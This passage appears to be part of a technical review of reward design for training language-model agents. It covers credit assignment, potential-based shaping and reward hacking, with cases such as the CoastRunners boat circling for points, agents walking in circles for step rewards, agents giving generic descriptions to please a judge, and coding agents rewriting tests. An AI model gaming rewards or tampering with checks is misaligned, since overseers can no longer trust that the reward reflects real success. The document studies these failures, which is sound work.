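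In a more direct comparison, Chen and colleagues trained agents from the same starting model with either the success reward alone or the full layered reward, then tested them on kinds of task that reinforcement learning had not covered. On EB-ALFRED's household tasks, the layered reward raised success from 46% to 60%. On the shorter robot-arm tasks, it added only 2.1 percentage points. Subgoal rewards alone or behaviour rewards alone brought limited gains.

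Judging from the published percentages, the test sets are small, with about 100 unseen household tasks and 96 unseen arm tasks. The gains therefore amount to 14 more successes on household tasks and two more on arm tasks. The sampling error on a single success rate is about five percentage points, so the household gain is probably real, but the arm gain could easily be chance.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to task length, arguing that dense rewards matter more when an episode takes 20 steps or more. That is plausible, but the rewards also differed. The household agent was rewarded for subgoals that were real parts of the task, while the arm agent only had to move the gripper near an object to earn its reward.

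Before reinforcement learning, the model already solved 47% of the unseen household tasks, and training on success alone left that rate unchanged. On the arm tasks, success-only training raised its score from 32.3% to about 41.7%. A lack of successes can't explain the household result, because a model that succeeds nearly half the time has plenty to learn from. The harder problem there was probably working out which of 20 or more turns had made the difference.

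Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model received rewards while training on TextWorld games. They gave a reward only for completion (one per 10.2 steps on average) or used intermediate rewards, which came every 2.9 or 1.2 steps on average. They tested each agent on 100 new games, of which the untrained model solved 29%.

| Algorithm | Reward every 10.2 steps | Every 2.9 steps | Every 1.2 steps |
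|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 41% | 29% | 58% |
| RLOO | 35% | 55% | 55% |

RLOO gained 20 points from the first increase in density and nothing from the second. PPO did best with the most frequent rewards, but at the middle density it did no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu describe PPO as benefiting from more frequent feedback, which leaves out the middle result. Each figure comes from 100 games, so the 12-point drop may be partly noise, but it is still a reason not to assume that any intermediate reward is better than none.

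Their test on programming tasks gave a larger difference. GRPO with a reward only for passing the full test suite scored 4.2%, barely above the untrained model's 4%. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, it scored 22%. The all-fail argument predicts this. If a model fully solves at most 4% of its attempts, at least 85% of groups of four contain no success, while the share of tests passed can still differ between failed attempts. An inconsistency in the reporting weakens the result. Wang and Ammanabrolu call these figures success rates, but state elsewhere that for programming they report the share of tests passed, which is the quantity the higher-scoring agent was trained on.

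### How a reward reaches the turns that earned it

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit for a reward. GRPO in its usual form does little credit assignment. *TAPO* (2026) explains that recent agent training usually treats each step as a separate sample but assigns it the whole rollout's advantage.

This also limits what a per-turn reward can do. Suppose the agent earns a point when the wing goes into the microwave. GRPO adds that point to the rollout's total and spreads the resulting advantage over every turn, including those spent looking in the wrong cupboard, so the update doesn't use the checker's information about when the subgoal was completed.

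PPO's value function allows finer credit. For each step, the training program computes how much better things went than predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Here $V(x_t)$ is the predicted return before the step and $V(x_{t+1})$ the prediction after it. The advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, each counting for less the further away it is:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

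In generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on what happened later in the rollout rather than on the value function.

Suppose the robot opens the microwave, puts the wing inside and walks away without switching it on. The predicted return is 0.3 before it opens the door, 0.5 after, and 0.7 once the wing is inside, but the episode ends without reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the surprises are +0.2 for opening the door, +0.2 for putting the wing in and −0.7 for leaving. If $\lambda = 0$, those are also the advantages, so only leaving counts as a mistake. If $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are −0.3, −0.5 and −0.7, so even opening the door counts as a mistake in this rollout. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are about +0.13, −0.15 and −0.70. A low $\lambda$ works well only if the value function's predictions are good, while a high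 $\lambda$ makes each step's advantage depend more on chance events later in the episode.

What counts as a step matters just as much, and there are three common choices.

**Token-level estimation** treats every token as a step. The value function has to predict the return after each word fragment, even halfway through a sentence about where the mug might be. This also puts many more steps between an action and its reward. Feng and colleagues report that ALFWorld episodes run up to 50 environment steps and more than 20,000 tokens, or about 400 tokens per environment step. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a prediction error 100 tokens later counts for 0.6% of its size. Information about a reward therefore reaches earlier tokens mainly through the value function's own predictions, a short stretch at a time.

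**Turn-level estimation** treats the agent's whole response as one step. The value function makes one prediction per turn, from the observation, the instruction and the history, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. With the same $\lambda$, a surprise ten turns later still counts for 60%. The drawback is that sound reasoning gets the same advantage as a badly written command that follows it.

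**Two-level estimation** calculates advantages for both turns and tokens. Wang and colleagues first compute an advantage for each turn from turn-level rewards. They assign it to the turn's last token, then work backwards through the turn's other tokens with a second GAE calculation, which has its own discount factor. Within the turn, the only reward is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Tokens in the same response can therefore get different advantages, and rewards from later turns still affect them through the turn-level calculation.

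Chen and colleagues compared all three with their layered reward. Turn-level estimation did best on the unseen tasks, with 60% against 48% for token-level estimation on household tasks and 43.8% against 35.4% on arm tasks. Two-level estimation was modestly better than token-level. Their two comparisons share an endpoint, so they fit into one table together with the scores before reinforcement learning:

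| Training | Unseen household tasks | Unseen arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 32.3% |
| Layered reward, token-level advantages | 48% | 35.4% |
| Success reward only, turn-level advantages | 46% | about 41.7% |
| Layered reward, turn-level advantages | 60% | 43.8% |

On the household tasks, the layered reward and turn-level credit together added 13 points, but neither helped without the other. On the arm tasks, credit assignment had about four times as much effect as the extra rewards. If adding reward levels brings no improvement, the problem may therefore be credit assignment, which more levels won't fix.

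Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about turns. A turn-level version of PPO averaged 0.55 over five kinds of task, while their own basic system, which uses token-level advantages, averaged 0.76. They argue that one advantage per turn can't capture what individual tokens contribute. But the two systems also differed in other ways, because theirs optimises over the whole interaction as well. Chen and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from demonstrations. Each group found its own method best, and neither result shows whether turns or tokens are the better unit in general.

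Adding two-level estimation and a reward for accurate scene descriptions raised the overall score of Wang and colleagues' system from 0.76 to 0.82. Sokoban, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.79, accounts for 60% of that gain. The totals don't show how much each change contributed because both were introduced at once. Training curves for each change alone suggest that the description reward helped consistently. Two-level estimation alone produced larger but erratic gains, and could make training unstable where intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. More precise credit assignment also made exploitation more efficient, as the generic descriptions that satisfied the language-model judge were particularly evident in agents trained with two-level estimation.

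### Finer credit without a new reward

Feng and colleagues designed group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) to give GRPO finer credit without a value function or additional reward. Agents attempting the same task often reach the same state, frequently because an action failed or the agent went in a circle. After collecting a group of rollouts, GiGPO finds every state that occurs more than once and compares the actions the agents took from it.

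Suppose that in one rollout the robot stands before the closed microwave with the wing in its hand and tries to put the wing in. Nothing happens, so the state repeats. It then opens the door, inserts the wing, closes the door and switches on the power, which earns 1. In a second rollout, the robot reaches the same state, carries the wing to the table and fails. The program now has three actions from one state. It scores each by the discounted reward that followed, here with $\gamma = 0.95$:

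| Action from the shared state | Discounted return | Step-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.86 | +0.76 |
| Try to insert the wing through the closed door | 0.81 | +0.65 |
| Carry the wing to the table | 0 | −1.41 |

The actions are ranked correctly, which plain GRPO wouldn't have done because it gives both actions in the successful rollout the same advantage. But the useless attempt still gets nearly as much credit as opening the door, because success followed both and their credit differs only by the discount. More rollouts through the same state are needed to push the useless action below average.

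The final advantage, as *State2State* (2026) writes it, adds this step-level part to the usual one for the whole rollout:

$$A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^E(\tau_i) + \omega\, A^S(a_t^{(i)})$$

$A^E$ compares complete rollouts, $A^S$ compares actions taken from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of $A^S$. When a state occurs only once, its action has no others to be compared with, so $A^S$ is 0. When every rollout fails under a success-only reward, both terms are 0. GiGPO can distribute reward more sensibly, but only if at least one rollout earns some.

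Finding repeated states requires no further rollouts and takes less than 0.002% of training time. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent divide the task into subgoals. At every turn, the agent writes whether it is keeping or switching its current subgoal, what that subgoal is, and its next action. When the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the agent might keep "find the cup" for six turns, then switch to "clean the cup". The subgoals only mark where one stretch of the rollout ends and the next begins. No checker tests them, and the agent gets no reward for reaching them.

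The training program then computes three advantages. For an action, it applies GAE within the current stretch, and the last step takes its prediction from the value of the state where the next stretch begins. For the choice of a subgoal, it treats the entire stretch as a single step, so a 30-turn episode may become a sequence of four decisions. For the choice between keeping and switching, it uses

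$$A_t^{\text{switch}} = (q_t - \beta_t)\,\bigl(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\bigr)$$

where $q_t$ is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if not, and $\beta_t$ is the probability it gave to switching. The second bracket is the predicted benefit of choosing a new subgoal over continuing with the old one, $o_{t-1}$. Once the robot has the cup, "find the cup" is no longer useful. If continuing is worth 0.4 and choosing afresh 0.7, an agent that had a 20% chance of switching gets +0.24 for doing so and −0.06 for keeping the old subgoal.

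Peng and colleagues compared the methods on ALFWorld with models of two sizes:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% |

The GiGPO figures come from Feng and colleagues' own paper. GiGPO's lead over the GRPO results here is large for the small model but only 5.4 points for the bigger one. GRPO does as well as PPO in this table, so it doesn't always perform as poorly as it did on the TextWorld games.

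Part of HiPER's lead comes from its three-part answer format. When Peng and colleagues trained the small model with ordinary PPO and the same format, it reached 81.3%. The format therefore accounts for 13 of the 27 points between PPO and HiPER, and the new advantages account for the other 14. The format did not improve GRPO's results.

HiPER helped most on tasks with several dependent parts. When the task was to find two objects and place both, the small model succeeded 91.3% of the time with HiPER, compared with 56.1% with PPO. Peng and colleagues prove that HiPER's action advantages vary no more than ordinary ones, though the proof assumes perfect value functions.

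### The case for a sparse reward

HiPER reached 97.4% with a reward for the outcome alone. A dense reward is one way to get an agent started, but the designer then has to get its proxies and weights right. With a success-only reward, the designer has only one checker to secure. The agent can still exploit that checker, but it can't earn reward for touching the microwave or describing the table.

Sparse reward mainly requires that some attempts succeed, and the success rate needed can be low. With HiPER's three-part format, the small model began at a 2.9% success rate, and even ordinary GRPO raised it to 69.8%. At the starting rate, about four in five groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the remaining fifth provided enough signal for learning to begin.

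Easier tasks can provide those first successes. Before training, the small model in Peng and colleagues' experiments solved 15.9% of the simplest ALFWorld tasks, which involve placing one object, and none of the tasks that require cooling an object first. After GRPO training on all six task types, it solved 67.8% of the cooling tasks. With a success-only reward, it could have learned almost nothing from those tasks at first. Skills such as finding and carrying objects presumably transferred from the easier types until the model began to solve cooling tasks too.

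Wang and Ammanabrolu tested such transfer. The small model solved 3% of TextWorld games with eight rooms and twelve objects. After PPO training only on games with eight rooms and three objects, it solved 51% of the twelve-object games, the same as a model trained on those games. In ALFWorld, a model trained on four other task types solved 82% of the pick-and-place tasks, while one trained on the same number of games, all pick-and-place, solved 63%.

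A longer step limit helps too. On games with a four-step solution, the untrained model succeeded 5% of the time when allowed six steps and 17% when allowed sixteen. After training, the success rates were 55% and 88%.

Demonstrations are usually the quickest way to a better starting model. Wang and Ammanabrolu's small model reached 85% on simple games after 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes of reinforcement learning, close to the 88% it reached with 5,000 episodes and no demonstrations. On harder, unseen games, the model trained with demonstrations scored 59%, compared with 12% for the one trained without them. The demonstrations have to come from the environment used for reinforcement learning. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model on ALFWorld demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning in TextWorld, or the reverse, its policy quickly collapsed.

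In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the starting model mattered more than the reward. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0 on every task when they trained it by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. When they trained it on plain demonstrations first, then used the same reinforcement learning, it solved 36% of the unseen household tasks. Using demonstrations with written reasoning, plus exercises such as putting shuffled actions back in order, raised that to 60%. This 24-point gain was larger than the 14-point gain from the layered reward.

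As models get stronger, a success-only reward will work for more tasks, but it does not yet work for tasks such as the laundry in Artificial Analysis' humanoid tests, where every attempt failed.

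## When added rewards change the goal

Added rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, and training then leads the agent away from the task. A 1999 theorem shows that one form of added reward never does this. Layered rewards for language-model agents mostly take other forms, and designers have a strong reason to choose them because of how the training algorithms work.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

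In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy reward. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective. This misspecification does no harm until the agent finds those behaviours. Reward hacking occurs when training makes an agent more likely to do things that score well on $\tilde{r}$ but badly on $r^*$.

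In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses what the designer intended. This definition does not require the agent to intend anything. Several other problems look similar but have different causes.

In an **honest failure**, the agent earns little of either reward, as when a robot drops the chicken wing on its way to the microwave. Partial credit makes some failures harder to classify. A robot that puts the wing inside and then runs out of turns has earned reward for real progress. Stopping there becomes reward hacking if training leads the agent to do it because it earns more than trying to finish.

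**Shortcut learning** means relying on something that merely happened to accompany success in training. If the microwave was always to the left of the sink, the agent may have learned to go left of the sink. The agent heats the wing in every training kitchen, so the reward was correct, and the agent fails only when the layout changes. In reward hacking, the reward is already wrong during training. Not all researchers make this distinction, and Wang, Tian and colleagues treat many shortcuts as a form of reward hacking.

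**Tampering** means changing the checker or the records it reads, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests its program must pass. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a separate challenge because designers usually assume that the agent can't affect the task specification. They think this assumption is sound in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They find the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could penalize tampering if its effects showed up in the state.

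In a **badly stated task**, the success test itself is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. They count this as specification gaming too. Going back to a success-only reward removes a fault in an added reward, but here the designer has to correct the success test itself.

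### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing ability.

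The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than human players' scores.

This was reward hacking, because the agent earned a high proxy reward without finishing the race. The high score rules out an honest failure. The behavior also wasn't a shortcut that broke down in new conditions, because circling didn't finish the race in training either. The agent hadn't tampered with anything, because the game counted the points correctly.

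It is less clear whether the task was badly stated. Krakovna and colleagues call the target points a shaping reward, an extra reward that makes a task easier to learn, and say the points changed the best policy from racing to circling. That suggests a separate reward for the race itself, but OpenAI's account mentions only the score. If the agent trained on the score alone, the mistake was using it as the goal, and removing the target points would have left the agent little to learn from.

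Other agents have learned to circle when they could earn the same reward repeatedly. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues report an agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, walked in circles, and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

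### A bonus for opening the fridge

Suppose a robot has to fetch milk from a fridge. It earns 10 for delivering the milk, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time it opens the fridge door. A robot that spends a 50-turn episode opening and closing the door earns 25, while one that opens it once and delivers the milk earns only 11. Without a step limit, the robot could keep doing this forever, and its discounted reward would total about 50 even with a discount factor of 0.99.

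The designer can fix this by rewarding changes in a number attached to the state, called its potential and written $\Phi(s)$. Here the potential is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two designs compare as follows:

| What happens in a turn | Bonus for each opening | Potential-based reward |
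|---|---|---|
| The door opens | +1 | +0.99 |
| The door stays open | 0 | −0.01 |
| The door closes | 0 | −1 |
| The door stays closed | 0 | 0 |

Opening the door earns a reward of 0.99. Closing it a turn later incurs a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the cycle's total reward is zero. If the robot leaves the door open longer, the closing penalty is discounted further, but small penalties for the extra turns make up the difference, and the total is still zero.

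### Why the best policy stays the same

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this method works for any potential. Add $F$ to the task reward, and every policy that was best before is still best, and no other policy becomes best. The proof takes one line. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

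The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

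Bahrpeyma (2026) explains the theorem's converse in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*: no other form of added reward is safe in every possible environment, but one may be safe in a particular environment. For example, the penalty for wrong moves in Zhai and colleagues' number game isn't potential-based, because moving away from the target and back adds a net penalty of 1. But the quickest route never incurs the penalty, so the best policy is the same with or without it.

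### The conditions

**The potential must be zero when the episode ends.** *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. One is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent receives 1,000 for reaching the worthless goal and 110 for reaching the good one. Setting both potentials to zero restores the correct choice.

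The same rule applies when a step limit ends the episode. If the fridge is still open at turn 50, the last step has to subtract reward for the open door. Otherwise, the robot gains reward by leaving it open. In a task that never ends, the potential only has to stay within fixed bounds, because discounting shrinks the last term towards zero.

**The discount factors must match.** If the designer computes $F$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ but the training program adds up the rewards without discounting, the robot permanently loses 0.01 of reward for each turn the fridge is open.

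The potential has to be a function of the state, not of which action the agent chose or how it described the scene. If the potential counts subgoals already reached, that count has to be part of the state. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also change over time, provided that each step adds the new potential of the state it enters and subtracts the old potential of the state it leaves.

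In *STO-RL*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model list a task's subgoals in order and assign each state to a stage $k$. Their potential is $-\frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{k}$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the step limit. They state that this preserves the best policy, but that requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, and theirs isn't.

Suppose a task has four stages, success is worth 1, every rollout lasts until the step limit, and discounting is negligible. A success earns $1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75$, a failure at stage 1 earns −1, and a failure at stage 3 earns about −0.33. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise gets stuck at stage 1 averages −0.30. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise gets stuck at stage 3 averages −0.01. Unless the program overrides the formula at the last step, the agent that succeeds less often ranks higher.

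The theorem also holds when the task reward is flawed. If the success test ignores a glass that the robot knocks off the counter, potential-based shaping won't correct that. Shaping alone wouldn't have fixed the boat race either. Rewriting the target points as a potential would have given every policy the same total, so the agent would still have needed a reward for finishing.

### Choosing a potential

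A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a state. Klassen points out that if the potential equalled the best achievable return exactly, the best achievable return after shaping would be zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. One of the original experiments used a grid in which the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. With $n$ flags collected and an estimated $t$ steps for the direct route to the goal, the potential was

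$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

If $t$ is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. This rewards subgoals in a form that satisfies the theorem.

Language models can now supply the estimate. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model scores each state from 0 to 1 for the current subgoal, and the potential is a multiple of that score. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a progress function for each subtask, and the combined progress is the potential. If these scores were used directly as rewards, agents could exploit the model's errors. When the scores are used as a potential, errors can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

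Potential-based shaping guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, and any bounded function of the state can serve as the potential. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) nonetheless argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments because nobody knows the true potential, and its own method gives up the guarantee in exchange for a useful training signal. Designers of web agents usually lack a helpful potential rather than a true one, and they often lack access to the full state. A household simulator at least provides the state.

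### Why the guarantee is little use to GRPO

The theorem concerns the best policy, but an agent in training may be far from it. Whether shaping speeds up learning depends on the algorithm, and the answer for GRPO is discouraging.

All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so potential-based shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. If eight attempts all fail under a success-only reward, their advantages are still zero after shaping. GiGPO's comparison of actions from a shared state has the same problem, because shaping changes the later return of each action by the same amount.

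PPO can benefit because its value function lets a reward count before the rollout is over. Suppose the value function is untrained and predicts zero everywhere, but the designer's potential rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the robot opens the microwave. Without discounting, opening the door immediately gives a result 0.2 better than predicted. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora showing that, for simple learners that store their value estimates in a table, shaping has exactly the same effect on their usual choices as starting those estimates at the potential $\Phi$. Shaping therefore gives value estimates a head start, but GRPO has no value estimates.

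To help GRPO when every attempt fails, an added reward has to give some failed rollouts a higher total than others. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode prevents this. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potential above zero so that the agent keeps an incentive to explore, and acknowledges that the best policy is then no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

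### Testing the layered rewards

The goal term in EmboMatrix comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. Let the potential be $\alpha$ times the number of true goal predicates. Without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential is the same for every rollout, so this sum equals the EmboMatrix goal term up to a constant. The term fails only the requirement that the potential be zero at the end, and meeting that requirement would cancel the whole term.

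Potential-based shaping couldn't help much in that system anyway, because training treats each complete plan as a single decision, so shaping would only add a constant to the reward. Lei and colleagues could not reward partial progress without also changing how complete plans rank against one another.

Rewarding each subgoal once, as Chen and colleagues do, is also nearly potential-based. If the potential is the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, including any it has since undone, then without discounting, each increase in the potential yields exactly the one-time bonus. But the agent keeps these bonuses when the episode ends, so it can still be better off collecting them than pursuing the task.

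Giving a bonus only once limits how much success an agent can trade for it. Suppose success earns a reward of $M$ and the added rewards in a rollout total between 0 and $B$. If one policy's success probability exceeds another's by more than $B/M$, it also has the higher expected total reward, whatever added rewards each collects. In the fridge example, giving the bonus only once makes $B = 1$ and $M = 10$, so the robot could give up at most ten percentage points of success for it. EmboMatrix limits its relevance reward in the same way by counting distinct objects. If every opening earns a bonus, only the length of the episode limits the total.

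Rewards for format, valid actions and accurate descriptions depend on what the agent writes or does, so they aren't functions of the simulator's state. A format bonus on every turn favours longer episodes. A penalty for invalid actions can discourage useful experiments. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether a drawer is locked may lose 0.5 reward by trying to open it.

Bahrpeyma describes a method called generalized reward matching that can make some of these bonuses safe. The agent receives a bonus, and the program subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. If the agent received a bonus of 0.5 for an accurate description at turn 3, the program would subtract about 0.54 at turn 10. Its inventors tested the method in sparse grid worlds. It would not help GRPO either, since the subtractions cancel the bonuses in the rollout's total.

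### Three glasses for certain or four at a risk

Suppose a robot has to put four glasses on a table, with one goal predicate for each glass. Policy A carries them one at a time and always runs out of turns after delivering the third. Policy B carries all four on a tray. It delivers them all with probability 0.7, and otherwise drops the tray and delivers none.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
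| Probability of completing the task | 0 | 0.7 |
| Expected number of true predicates | 3 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Expected goal reward with EmboMatrix weights | 22.5 | 21 |

A earns a higher summed reward than B, although A never completes the task. If both behaviours appear in the same GRPO groups, A's rollouts score higher on average, so training shifts the agent towards A. B's expected reward would overtake A's if B's success rate passed 75%. That might have happened with practice, but an agent that has switched to A no longer practises B.

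This counts as reward hacking only if the designer wants the complete set, and we can't tell that from the reward totals. A family that would be happy with three glasses and unhappy about four broken ones might prefer A, in which case the sum is a reasonable measure of what they want.

A bonus for completing the whole task changes the comparison. With a bonus of $M$ and 1 point per glass, a tray policy that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $p(4+M)$, so it beats A when

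$$M > \frac{3}{p} - 4$$

A bonus of 0.3 is enough at $p = 0.7$, but at $p = 0.1$ the bonus has to exceed 26. With Chen and colleagues' household weights, 4 for success and 1 for each subgoal, the tray would earn more reward on average once it worked more than 37.5% of the time. A bonus that protects a nearly mastered strategy may therefore be far too small to protect one the agent has only just discovered.

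### When two rewards cannot disagree

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe no matter how training proceeds. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under two reward functions. The functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One reward may still rate two policies equally when the other prefers one of them, so an unhackable proxy can ignore some differences between policies. The summed reward and the success reward are hackable because they rank the two glass-carrying policies in opposite orders.

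The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A higher proxy score then means at least one more clean room among those two. The robot can lose at most one room by skipping the kitchen, so the true reward never falls when the proxy score rises, and the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot gets a higher proxy score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms, even though the true reward is lower, so the pair is hackable.

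The safe case depends on the robot making all-or-nothing choices. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so its expected proxy reward and true reward are both 0.5. Another policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which gives it an expected proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, even though the proxy still counts both the attic and the bedroom.

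Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one gives every policy the same return. Their proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

The condition is so strict because expected return is a weighted sum. The reward for each state-action pair is weighted by how often the policy is expected to reach that pair, with later visits counting for less. If these weights are used as coordinates, each policy is a point in space, and each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. Unless the two reward functions share that direction, some move raises one return while lowering the other. Such a move is possible when the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy.

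It doesn't help to look only at policies that already score well on the proxy, or only at policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still contain small variations in every direction.

If the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward function there is another that ranks the policies differently, isn't constant, and is still unhackable. Gradually rotating the reward's direction finds one, because two policies must tie before they swap places, and at the tie the new reward no longer distinguishes them but hasn't reversed their order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the smallest useful set, which contains only a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward. Its guarantee covers only the comparison between those two, not the intermediate policies that training produces.

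Potential-based shaping meets even the strict condition, because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A proxy that really simplifies the goal can't meet that condition across all policies.

### Good enough under limited optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replies that this standard is too restrictive to be useful. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a threshold for the true reward. A result should count as reward hacking only if it falls below that threshold, not whenever it falls short of the best possible result.

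Whether an agent counts as hacking depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. One option is the rate the agent would have had without the added reward. By that measure, the agent that walked in circles for a reward of 0.02 a step wasn't hacking, because it succeeded 5% of the time, while agents trained without shaping averaged 2.3%. But it had clearly learned to collect the reward for each step, and agents with hand-written rewards solved the task every time.

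Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as seriously as one with high proxy reward and low true reward, although training is unlikely to find the first kind. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. They suggest ignoring small losses of true reward, or weighting each disagreement between the two rewards by how likely training is to encounter it.

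Designers then have to decide how far to optimise. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In over-optimisation, the true reward first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the fall was sudden. They also report that when Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, training led to reward hacking in five.

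Over-optimisation can have different causes. A learned judge may become unreliable when the agent's outputs are unlike anything in the judge's training data. A fixed formula doesn't have this problem, but a more skilled agent can reach behaviours for which the formula was always wrong.

With Chen and colleagues' robot-arm reward, for instance, an agent earns more reward by stalling than by finishing only if it describes the scene well. If its descriptions earn an average of $d$ per turn, finishing on turn 5 earns $5d + 3$ and stalling for all 15 turns earns $15d$, leaving aside discounting and the rewards for approaching objects, so stalling earns more once $d$ exceeds 0.3. Until the agent's descriptions reach that level, it earns more by finishing, and learning to describe the scene may well help it finish.

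Developers can limit optimization by stopping early or by penalizing distance from a reference model, as GRPO does. PPO's clipping protects less because it limits each update but not the total change over many updates. Limits that work for one model may not work for another. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so a reward that worked for one agent may fail for a more capable one.

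## Success checks that read the simulator's state

Designers trust the task-success level of the reward most. A state check reads facts from the simulator's records, so an agent can't pass by describing its work well, as it might with a learned judge. The check also takes little computing time and always gives the same result for the same state. But that result can be wrong if the goal predicates don't match the instruction, or if the simulator reached the state through incorrect physics.

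### From an instruction to a verdict

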